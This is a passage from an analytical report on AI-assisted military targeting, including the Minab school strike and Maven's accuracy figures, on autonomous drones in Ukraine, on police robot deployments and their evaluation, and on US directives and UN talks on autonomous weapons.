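The average does not mean that each target got four minutes of attention, because many people could work at once and analysts had selected many fixed targets long before the war. Nobody outside the military can work out how much attention each target received without knowing how many people reviewed the targets and how long they took.

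Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to strike and when. No published evidence contradicts them on who gave formal approval, but their statements do not show whether those people could have noticed a mistake.

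### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of the same compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

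After a deadly strike on a school in Iran, early suspicion fell on AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed human analysts instead. They said the base was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades. People would have checked the entry again a day or two before the attack, but without comparing old and new satellite photographs, they had little reason to doubt it. The sources thought AI was less likely to make this error because even an internet search could have turned up the school.

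In September, Bloomberg described an unpublished internal Pentagon investigation that gave a more complicated account. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that an intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. The order for an overwhelming first attack left little time to finalise targets. The military had also cut the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. i24NEWS's *كيف قُصفت مدرسة في إيران؟* reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

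Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that investigators named reliance on AI as a contributing factor. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This would be an error of omission, since they trusted the absence of a warning. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. After the attack, the company built tools to look for such inconsistencies, which suggests that staff had relied on a check that Maven did not yet perform well, or at all.

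These claims have different degrees of support:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Preliminary and later inquiries, as officials described them to the press | Well supported, though Washington had not formally accepted responsibility by September |
| The targeting database was out of date | The same inquiries and satellite photographs | Well supported, but the findings are unpublished |
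| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials familiar with the later inquiry | Reported as one cause among several; Palantir denies fault |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg, as summarised by EconoTimes | Reported, without published records |
| AI decided to attack the school | No investigation | Unsupported; the Pentagon says that people decide |

The fourth claim comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) and is compatible with human error. If a database lists a school as a naval base, software that draws on it may recommend the school as a target without misreading any images. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because the software is one part of a larger system of people,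 data and procedures. The reported findings support this view, since apparently nobody had both the analyst's knowledge of the changes and the planners' power to remove the target.

A United Nations-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and another Iranian town. The finding is about how the attacks were carried out and does not depend on whether AI contributed.

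### Where the accuracy figures came from

Mother Jones wrote that Claude's target selection was reportedly about 60 percent accurate in good conditions and 30 percent in bad weather. But according to Air Force Times, the figures describe how often Maven correctly identified objects, which was about 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as poor visibility. It attributes the numbers to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report.

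The figures therefore predate the Iran war by about two years and measure image recognition, not a language model's ranking of targets. American forces were already using Maven's image software in combat at the time. A Central Command official told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for American strikes in Iraq, and Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted those strikes had killed one civilian. The software may have improved since 2024, and it may perform differently on Iranian buildings than on the objects in the test.

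The 60 percent score measures image recognition, so it cannot be used to calculate how many strikes on the 13,000 targets hit the wrong thing. A system can fail to recognise a lorry in a photograph without anyone bombing it, and analysts can reject a false identification. Many targets in Iran were also fixed sites that people had listed years earlier. In Minab, the reported problem was an old record, which an image-recognition score would not measure.

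If human analysts were right 84 percent of the time on the same images, they caught many objects that the software missed, but they were also wrong in about one case in six. The figures are a reason to check the software's work, but they don't establish that human checking is reliable.

### Drones in Ukraine

Software can separately take over several steps of a drone attack: finding possible targets, choosing one, steering towards it and deciding to strike. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that his company builds semi-autonomous drones but leaves the decision to strike to an operator, to avoid hitting civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to her said the same.

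Jamming encourages companies to automate the steering of drones. An operator normally needs a radio link to see through the drone's camera and send commands. If the enemy jams the link as the drone approaches its target, the drone may crash or miss. Onboard software can keep following the target the operator selected and steer the drone the rest of the way without the link. The operator still chooses the target, as a pilot firing a homing missile does, but may be unable to stop the attack if a civilian appears in the last few seconds.

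An operator can command a strike before the link is lost or at the moment of impact, and only the later command allows for late changes. Matviyuk says an operator always commands the strike, but this does not make clear how his company's drones behave when jamming prevents contact. If they then searched for new targets by themselves, they would be autonomous weapons.

Matviyuk said that automatic targeting could detect fewer than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged. He thought it would work better in a large offensive against exposed equipment. His company wants to keep reducing the work operators do. Humans in Ukraine may remain in control partly because the software is still limited, so better software could weaken that control unless commanders have other reasons to keep a person involved.

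Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones and ground robots as a source of tactical advantage in Ukraine, but neither they nor Matviyuk gave a figure for soldiers' lives saved. A drone can replace a soldier on a dangerous approach, but both sides use drones, and the enemy's drones make the front more dangerous. Counting the lives saved would require estimating how many soldiers would have died on the same missions without autonomous steering, and how many missions commanders ordered only because they had such drones.

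### Who became safer

Coalition forces in 2003 benefited most clearly, because Patriot batteries intercepted missiles that could have killed them, but the same batteries also killed three allied airmen. Drone operators in Ukraine probably benefit too, because they can attack from a distance, and automatic steering may spare them from repeating a failed mission.

It is harder to say whether targeting software protected American soldiers in Iran. Rapid attacks might destroy launchers before they fire, but the military has published no estimate of the losses this prevented. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. According to an Army report seen by CBS News (*Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*), allied forces intercepted most of the incoming attacks but failed to detect this drone. Neither the interceptions nor the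 failure shows what AI targeting contributed. Similarly, the published allegations about Gaza concern the danger to Palestinians and do not measure how much safer Lavender made Israeli troops.

None of the four cases is good evidence that civilians became safer. The Defense Science Board's summary has no finding about civilians. If the allegations about Gaza are true, civilians there were probably in greater danger, because a fast supply of names made more attacks possible and the checks were too brief to protect people named by mistake. In Iran, software might have prevented some mistaken strikes without anyone reporting it. But a large and technically advanced targeting system did not prevent the deaths in Minab, which resulted from an error that public information could have exposed.

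A person's ability to refuse depended on both time and information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either, because it believed a missile was heading for its position and its means of identification were unreliable. The officers who described Lavender could apparently have taken longer, but their superiors did not require it, and 20 seconds was not enough to examine the intelligence. In Minab, more time alone might not have helped, because a reviewer could have studied the entry for an hour and still approved it if the file listed the site as a "naval base" and contained no recent photograph or note from the analyst. A Ukrainian operator who can see the target through a camera seems better placed to refuse, at least until the drone loses contact.

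### Why the record cannot settle the question of safety

Governments are quicker to publish evidence of speed than of error. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer wrote that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He was arguing that Musk's data centres were important to national security. By then, Central Command had had the findings on the Iran school strike for about two months, according to a CNN-based report in Egypt Independent. An official said the delay was needed to examine failures that went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July. The Pentagon had not published them by late October.

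Even the Patriot inquiry, the most open of the four, published only a summary of its classified report. Leaks partly correct this imbalance, but neither official successes nor leaked failures are a fair sample of all attacks. A whistleblower is more likely to describe a bad approval than a routine one, and journalists have little reason to write about a school that reviewers removed from a target list.

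Even a full list of attacks would not show whether AI made targeting safer, because that requires a comparison. If people had reviewed the same 13,000 targets without AI, they might have made more mistakes through overwork, or they might have looked up the school. But without Maven, the United States might have attacked only 5,000 targets and checked them more carefully, or fought a longer war in which more people died. AI could therefore lower the risk of error in each strike and still increase the number of civilians killed, or do the reverse.

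How much AI contributed to the Minab attack depends on what its use is compared with. People had created the outdated record before the war, so the same attack could have happened without AI. But a slower campaign would have given someone more time to find the mistake, and staff who did not expect software to warn them might have checked more carefully.

Militaries could answer part of the question without another war by extending exercises with planted errors. They could give the same set of old target files to analysts working alone, to software, and to analysts using the software, all under the time limits of a real campaign. This could show which arrangement catches the most errors per target, but not how many more targets a commander would attack once the software made it possible. A public estimate would therefore also need wartime figures for recommendations, rejections, strikes and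 civilian deaths.

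## Records of police robots in use and the disputes over them

Armies keep most of their targeting records secret. The public knows more about the robots American police use, because police departments must answer to city councils and prosecutors, but it rarely knows enough to tell whether the robots made anyone safer. The fiercest disputes have been about robots that might kill a suspect. Officers steered those robots, so people argued much more about killing from a distance and who may order it than about automated decisions.

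### A bomb on a robot in Dallas

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, opened fire on police at the end of a protest in Dallas over police killings of Black men. He killed five officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians. Officers cornered him in a hallway of El Centro College, where a negotiator spoke to him for roughly four hours, according to Police1's *Timeline*. Johnson refused to surrender and falsely claimed that there were explosives around the city centre.

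After about two hours of talks, Police Chief David Brown told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in the line of fire. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that the team improvised a plan in 15 to 20 minutes. The plan was to attach about a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot that the department had owned since 2008. Brown approved it, a senior corporal drove the robot down the hallway by remote control, and the explosion killed Johnson at about 1:30 a.m. No American police force is known to have deliberately killed a suspect this way before then.

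Brown defended the decision by citing the danger to his officers. "This wasn't an ethical dilemma, for me," he told CNN. Commanders had considered waiting Johnson out, approaching him from above and using specialised weapons, and had rejected each option as too dangerous. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that investigators later collected 118 shell casings from the 44-foot hallway between Johnson and the negotiators, so walking down it would have put an officer at serious risk. The casings are much weaker evidence that waiting was too dangerous. Johnson's talk of explosives may have made waiting seem dangerous, because a hidden bomb could have killed people elsewhere, but the public learned little about how commanders had weighed this risk.

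In January 2018 prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. Grand juries examine every police shooting there, so the review did not imply that prosecutors suspected a crime. The decision did not establish whether the bomb was the safest option or when police could use one again. Officials had earlier refused to give the Associated Press and other news organisations the transcripts of the negotiations and other records because the investigation was still open.

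The Dallas case had no responsibility gap of the kind philosophers fear from autonomous weapons, because a named chief gave the order, a named officer drove the robot, and the chief defended the decision in public. But outsiders had to take his reasons largely on trust. Some civil liberties advocates feared the killing set a troubling precedent, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016).

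### San Francisco's eight days

Six years after the improvised use of a robot in Dallas, San Francisco considered giving its police standing authority for similar uses. A new state law required the city's elected Board of Supervisors to approve the police department's military-style equipment, including robots the department had owned for years. Mission Local (2022) reported that Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing the draft policy, added a sentence that barred the police from using robots to apply force to anyone.

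The police replaced Peskin's sentence with wording that allowed a robot to use deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and the danger outweighed any other force option (Government Technology, *San Francisco PD Releases Draft of Robot Deadly Force Policy*). Peskin let the draft go forward because the police argued that lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

San Francisco's supervisors approved the police robot policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. The San Francisco Police Department said that day, in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), that it had no plans to put guns on its robots. In extreme circumstances, a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building and incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person inside, which the department acknowledged might kill. Trained officers would steer the robot,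 and only the chief or one of two other senior commanders could authorise the charge.

Police Chief William Scott called lethal robots a last resort for a time when mass violence was becoming more common. Opponents doubted that police would keep them as a last resort. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned of "mission creep", in which police acquire equipment for emergencies and end up using it routinely. KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Letting SFPD Deploy Robots That Use Lethal Force* reports that Supervisor Dean Preston, who voted no, found it shocking that the board would consider lethal robots two years after a national reckoning with unjustified police killings, especially of Black and brown people.

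The policy partly addressed the worry about mission creep by letting only three people at the top of the department give the order, whereas an officer with a pistol may have to decide alone, in a second, whether to shoot. But a later board could add people to the list, and a senior commander can also approve a hasty plan. The step from one killing in Dallas to a proposed standing power in San Francisco gives the worry some support, although American police had still rarely used robots against suspects.

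On 5 December, dozens of protesters gathered outside City Hall with the three supervisors who had voted no. Some held signs reading "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots." The next day the board reversed itself. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports that Supervisor Gordon Mar had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities. Preston said the public had not had enough time to comment on the first proposal. Supporters of lethal use replied that nothing of substance had changed in a week.

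Reports differ on the vote for the ban. San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) gives it as 8 to 3, while the Associated Press report in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) calls it unanimous. They may be describing different votes, since the wider equipment policy, which included the ban, passed unanimously. The board also sent the question of lethal robots back to a committee and kept the option of allowing them later. Police could still use robots to inspect dangerous places and remove bombs.

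Supporters were right that neither the robots nor the evidence about them had changed, but more residents now knew about the plan and objected. The film slogans suggest that some protesters imagined robots acting alone, but Preston's objection would apply to any new way for police to kill. A promise to keep a human in the loop could not have satisfied him, because the policy already put people in control of both the robot and the explosive.

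Police in Oakland wanted robots with shotguns, but dropped the idea after public opposition and chose pepper spray instead. Isaacs and colleagues describe a similar retreat by Axon, the company that makes Tasers, which announced a Taser-carrying drone as an answer to mass shootings, then paused development without abandoning the idea.

The San Francisco Police Department's *AB481 Annual Report 2025* lists 17 remotely piloted ground robots. The department used only one type, the small Throwbot, in operations, seven times in the year, and reported no complaints, injuries or breaches of the rules. Seven operations are too few to prove much. Even if one in five led to an injury, there would be about a 21 percent chance of no injuries in seven operations. The figures also can't show whether an officer would have been hurt if no robot had been available.

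### New York's robot dog and subway robot

New York's police leased Spot, the robot dog from the shopping-mall study, to send into dangerous places ahead of officers. It has cameras, lights and a two-way audio link. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called such machines "surveillance ground drones" and objected that police were testing them on low-income communities of colour. Critics also questioned the expense while the city was short of money. The department returned the robot in 2021.

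The police revived the programme in 2023 and then bought two of the robots, according to a Bloomberg article that HuffPost Greece reprinted. The published accounts of the withdrawal and the return include no figures on injuries or crime. Public anger led to the withdrawal, but there is no sign that the police brought the robots back because of new evidence about safety.

In April of the same year, Knightscope announced that its K5 robot would patrol a Manhattan subway station. Mayor Eric Adams said that cities had to use new technology to keep people safe, and the company advertised the robot as support for police departments struggling to recruit. It also repeated a claim that one of its robots had reduced crime in a California park. This appears to be the Huntington Park case that Isaacs and colleagues doubted.

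The robot operated overnight at Times Square station until the trial expired in 2024. According to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, it was by then reportedly sitting unused in an empty shop. City leaders did not respond when reporters asked why they had not renewed the contract, so it is not publicly known whether the robot failed to reduce crime, cost too much or lost its political sponsor.

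### Ten months in a parking garage

Police in Dublin, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, put a Knightscope robot called DubBot in a public parking garage on 25 July 2025. Fox News says the robot is meant to deter crime, support emergency response and give the city another way to watch a busy place. Before DubBot arrived, some people in Ohio feared that new police technology, including drones and robots, would erode privacy, according to WYSU's *Ohio police use robots, drones and AI to help fight crime* (2025).

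Dublin ended its trial of DubBot, a police robot, on 12 May 2026 because the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reports that the robot had identified no crimes, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. The city had paid $128,080 for two robots for a year but deployed only one. An expected refund would bring the cost down to $67,548, or about $230 a day over the 291-day trial.

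These results suggest that the robot was a poor way to catch offenders. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence, because a robot that scared off every thief would also have had no crimes to report. To measure deterrence, Dublin would have had to compare thefts and break-ins at the garage before and during the patrols.

Even that comparison would now be hard to interpret. The City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology* says that the garage has also gained mirrors and gate arms at its entrance and exit since the trial began. If break-ins fell, the gates might be the cause. The city also says its fixed number-plate readers have helped with more than 130 investigations since summer 2024. Dublin chose what to count as a success, and the readers cover the main roads into and out of the city while the robot covered one garage. Still, the contrast suggests that a camera can help detectives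 without moving around.

### At least 13 of 21 have ended

Dublin's experience is fairly typical. For the 404 Media article, the nonprofit outlet Proof News searched news reports and contacted contract holders, and found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015. At least 13 of these had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and the most cancellations.

The count probably misses some programmes, particularly unreported private ones. It also doesn't mean that 13 robots failed, because a trial can end when the money runs out. Salem, Oregon, cited lack of funding when it ended a three-month trial of three robots in a downtown garage in April 2026. After a month's test in 2024, managers at San Antonio's airport declined a one-year lease costing $21,000 because the robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around, and responded poorly when a door alarm sounded.

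The robots can also cause harm themselves. In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a Californian shopping centre rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company said he had run backwards into the robot.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, accepts that a visible camera can sometimes deter crime, but he calls the robots "security theater". He thinks they mostly signal that someone is doing something about crime, and that it isn't clear they prevent or solve more of it than people do. Knightscope's own strategy partly supports his view. It bought a security-guard company in 2026, and Bosch (2026) reports in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* that Knightscope's executives have been explaining to analysts how they will combine robots with guards.

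### Feeling safer in Atlanta

The most favourable reports come from apartment complexes around Atlanta, where a security company called Undaunted deploys robot dogs. IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes a video in which one of the robots orders away two people who were allegedly trying to break into cars, and they run off. The company's founder says a person talks through every robot, so the order may have come from a guard somewhere safer.

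One tenant said she felt safer because she no longer heard gunshots, screaming or fighting. A property manager said that people used to gather in the car park after hours to sell drugs and break into cars, and that 99.5 percent of the apartments were now occupied. Some people who commented on the video online found the machines eerie and dystopian.

The tenant's relief matters whether or not crime fell, because someone who feels safe may be more willing to go out in the evening. Her account is also more direct evidence than the interviews in which people imagined a robot from photographs. But she is only one tenant, and others who disliked the robot may have moved out or kept quiet. The manager has an interest in describing the complex as safe, and the high occupancy rate could also reflect low rents or a housing shortage. IBTimes UK states in its summary that the robots cut crime but gives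 no count of crimes before or after they arrived.

Undaunted also wants contracts with police forces. A police department that relied on these reports would be buying the robot based on a video, a tenant's impression and the manager's account.

### Hangzhou's count

Police in the Chinese city of Hangzhou have published much larger numbers. Since 1 May 2026 they have stationed robots at road junctions to tell cyclists and other riders to stop behind the line and pedestrians to cross properly. According to police figures reported by the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026), the robots have provided more than 11,000 services to the public, deterred more than 230,000 traffic violations, and reduced pressure on officers at the main junctions in rush hour by 30 to 50 percent.

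The police produced all these figures themselves, and LaPresse does not explain how. A robot can count its warnings, but not how many people would have broken the rules without them. If it reminds everyone who waits at a crossing, most of the "deterred" violations would not have happened anyway. Less "pressure" could mean fewer officers at a junction, shorter shifts or an impression that the work had become easier. LaPresse also gives no collision figures, which would help show whether the robots prevented injuries, the purpose of traffic rules.

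The police have kept and upgraded the robots. Earlier models could watch in only one direction, but the new ones turn to follow traffic. LaPresse doesn't report what residents think.

### Immigration officers and other dangerous entries

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots and their equipment. The agency wants the robots to inspect buildings and assess dangers before officers enter, according to HuffPost Greece. At about $75,000 each, the money would buy 13 to 26 robots, or fewer after equipment costs.

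The safety argument for the plan is reasonable, since an officer at a screen can't be shot through a door. But a family inside the building might not feel safer, especially if they distrust the immigration authorities as the interviewee from Tacoma did.

Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) reports that about 2,000 of the robot dogs, called Spot, are in operation worldwide, mostly in industry, and that police interest has surged in the past two years. More than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada now use them. After a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers, state police sent Spot to corner him, then used tear gas and arrested him. The trooper who steered the robot said it "did its job".

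The Hyannis arrest is a much better argument for police robots than Dallas, because the robot helped to end the danger without killing anyone. However, officers might have done this with tear gas alone, and police and manufacturers have little reason to publicise operations in which a robot failed, for example by getting stuck on stairs.

### What a sound evaluation would need

To test whether a patrol robot reduces crime, a city would need to know how much crime there was before the robot arrived and how crime changed over the same period in similar places without one. It would also have to check the nearby streets, because thieves who avoid the robot may steal there instead, an effect called *displacement*.

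The following example uses invented numbers of car break-ins.

| Place | Year before | Year with the robot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage with the robot | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Similar garage without a robot | 40 | 32 | −8 |
| Streets around the robot's garage | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Streets around the other garage | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a 40 percent fall in break-ins, or 16 fewer. But the garage without a robot also had eight fewer, perhaps because of better lighting or a milder winter, so the robot can account for at most eight of the 16. The surrounding streets had six more break-ins, although the comparison suggests the number there should not have changed. The robot would then have moved six break-ins to those streets and prevented two.

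However, chance could produce differences of this size. If break-ins happen independently of one another, a place that averages 40 a year will often have 34 or 46. A city would need about nine pairs of garages like these to clearly distinguish an average reduction of eight from chance, and more than 250 pairs to confirm a net reduction of two. A ten-month trial of one robot in one garage could have detected only a very large effect.

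Cities tend to call for a robot after an unusually bad spell of crime, and crime often falls after such a spell anyway. Assigning robots at random among equally troubled garages would deal with this. A city with only one robot could instead move it at random between several garages every few weeks and compare the weeks with and without it. But if thieves stay away for weeks after the robot leaves, the comparison will understate its effect. This may have happened in Salem, where a police sergeant said that complaints about the garage were "drastically down" since the robots had left. Nobody knew whether the cause was new traffic-calming measures or a lasting effect of the patrols.

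Evaluators should also count the crimes that victims report rather than those the robot detects, because a good camera can raise the number of recorded offences even as actual crime falls. They should have no stake in the contract and publish their results even if the city cancels the contract.

A fair test would also compare the robot with other uses of the money. Dublin's original price came to about $64,000 per robot per year. Private guards earn about $40,000 a year on average, according to 404 Media, but each works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so covering every hour would take more than four guards and about $175,000 in wages. The robot is much cheaper per hour if it runs most of the time, but a guard can calm an argument or help someone who has collapsed. A gate arm is another option and requires no wages.

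Researchers would have to measure feelings of safety separately, by questioning people at both kinds of site before and during the patrols. They should include people who have stopped using the garage, since a survey of current users would miss them.

To test whether robots protect officers, a police department would have to compare similar emergencies, such as armed people barricaded alone in a house, some with a robot available and some without. Police send robots to their most dangerous calls, so officers may suffer more injuries on calls with a robot even if it protects them. The department should record injuries and deaths among officers, suspects and bystanders, and how long the police waited before using force. Those records would help to test whether keeping officers at a distance makes them more or less restrained.

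## Who has authority to decide under laws, directives and treaties

In Dallas, a police chief approved an improvised plan to kill a gunman with a robot. Laws, military directives and treaties can establish in advance who may give such an order and what that person must know first. Most existing rules specify who may approve a machine before anyone uses it, but they require much less of the person on duty when the machine is about to use force.

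### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons comes mainly from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, an internal order issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes its central requirement, that the weapons' design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

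The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American officials have explained that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgment without controlling the weapon by hand. A commander may exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own target. A captain who switches on an anti-missile gun at sea would easily meet this standard. A commander who sent a weapon into a city to look for enemy fighters might also meet it, if officials thought that choosing the city and the hour was enough judgment.

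Most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, before formal development begins, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second, before forces receive the weapon. They look for evidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and stops or prompts its operator for instructions if it can't stay within those limits. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the need is urgent, though lawyers must still examine the weapon. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised guns that defend ships and bases against very fast attacks.

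It is therefore clear who approved a weapon, but a different person later uses it and may never have seen the test results. The directive requires operators to be trained and to follow the law of war. It sets no minimum time or information for deciding on an attack.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the update could lead to a major change in policy.

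The memorandum requires AI systems to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but a weapon can follow every order it receives and still attack something that nobody in the chain of command has looked at.

American targeting doctrine, which guides how forces choose what to attack, may be changing as well. According to a second-hand account on the Russian news site Mail.ru, the revised doctrine allows AI to start an action itself while a person watches. This would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The doctrine reportedly also includes a warning that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said the technology now in use does not select and strike targets by itself.

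Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, as long as people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend", the Associated Press reported. That confidence would have to come from tests, so the officials who review weapons would matter more and the operator less.

### The Red Cross proposal and the UN draft

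Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* explains that the ICRC wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, which would take some of these decisions away from officials and commanders altogether. One is any weapon whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control. The other is any weapon designed or used to attack human beings directly, which commanders could not authorise even if it had performed well in tests.

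For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has proposed limits on the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, along with supervision by someone who can step in and switch the weapon off in time. The anti-missile gun could satisfy these limits, so the ICRC and the Pentagon might well agree about it while disagreeing about a reliable machine that hunts soldiers, which the directive does not rule out. The UN and the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules in August 2026 and warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

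States have discussed such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty or a set of recommendations. The Netherlands chaired the group and repeatedly revised a draft called the "rolling text". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 supported this a year later. Automated Decision Research belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so it has an interest in showing that support is growing.

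The May 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the terms preferred by the Pentagon ("judgment") and by campaigners ("control"). The phrase keeps much of the flexibility of the American wording. Two states could both accept it and still disagree about whether a commander who chose the area and hours of an attack, but none of its targets, had met the standard.

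### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Excélsior reports 163 votes in favour and five against, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted no. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

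The resolution had the support of 92 percent of the countries that voted, but it could not oblige anyone to negotiate. The conference that could start formal talks met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and decided by consensus, so a single objection could stop a proposal. Support for binding rules was also narrower than the vote suggests. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries wanted them fairly soon. Some governments may have found it easier to vote for negotiations in general than for a legal duty, and some that voted in New York are not members of the convention.

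Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. The Brazilian ambassador argued that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Campaigners added that the weapons are fairly cheap and could spread quickly, that errors on a battlefield kill people, and that there may be nobody responsible for those errors. These arguments favor acting early because governments will find it harder to give up a weapon once their armies depend on it.

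In early October, the United States proposed that states spend five years working on a non-binding instrument. The ICRC and campaigners wanted the work finished in one year. American officials have long said that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and that automation can make attacks more accurate. Russia has also argued in earlier talks that existing law is enough. Advocacy groups instead attribute these positions to the leading developers' desire for more freedom to build the weapons, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

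Both explanations could be true. A government may sincerely believe that current law is adequate and also benefit from the absence of a stricter one. Opponents also make the more practical argument that inspectors would struggle to check compliance. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. This is a serious problem for a treaty that merely requires human approval. A ban on using machines against people would be somewhat easier to enforce, because investigators could at least look into particular attacks.

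Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". She regards this position as calculated ambiguity.

The conference ended with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol to the convention. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes his video message to the conference, in which he asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered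 down, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The mandate goes further than the 2023 one because states have now agreed to develop an instrument, not only its elements. But it does not yet require any government to keep a person in any decision. Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined. The five countries that voted no in October include the United States and Israel, where companies make the Patriot and the Harpy respectively.

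### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats argued over a treaty, the American company Anthropic tried to limit autonomous weapons by contract. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other AI companies each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department. Negotiations over how the department could use Anthropic's model Claude broke down the following winter.

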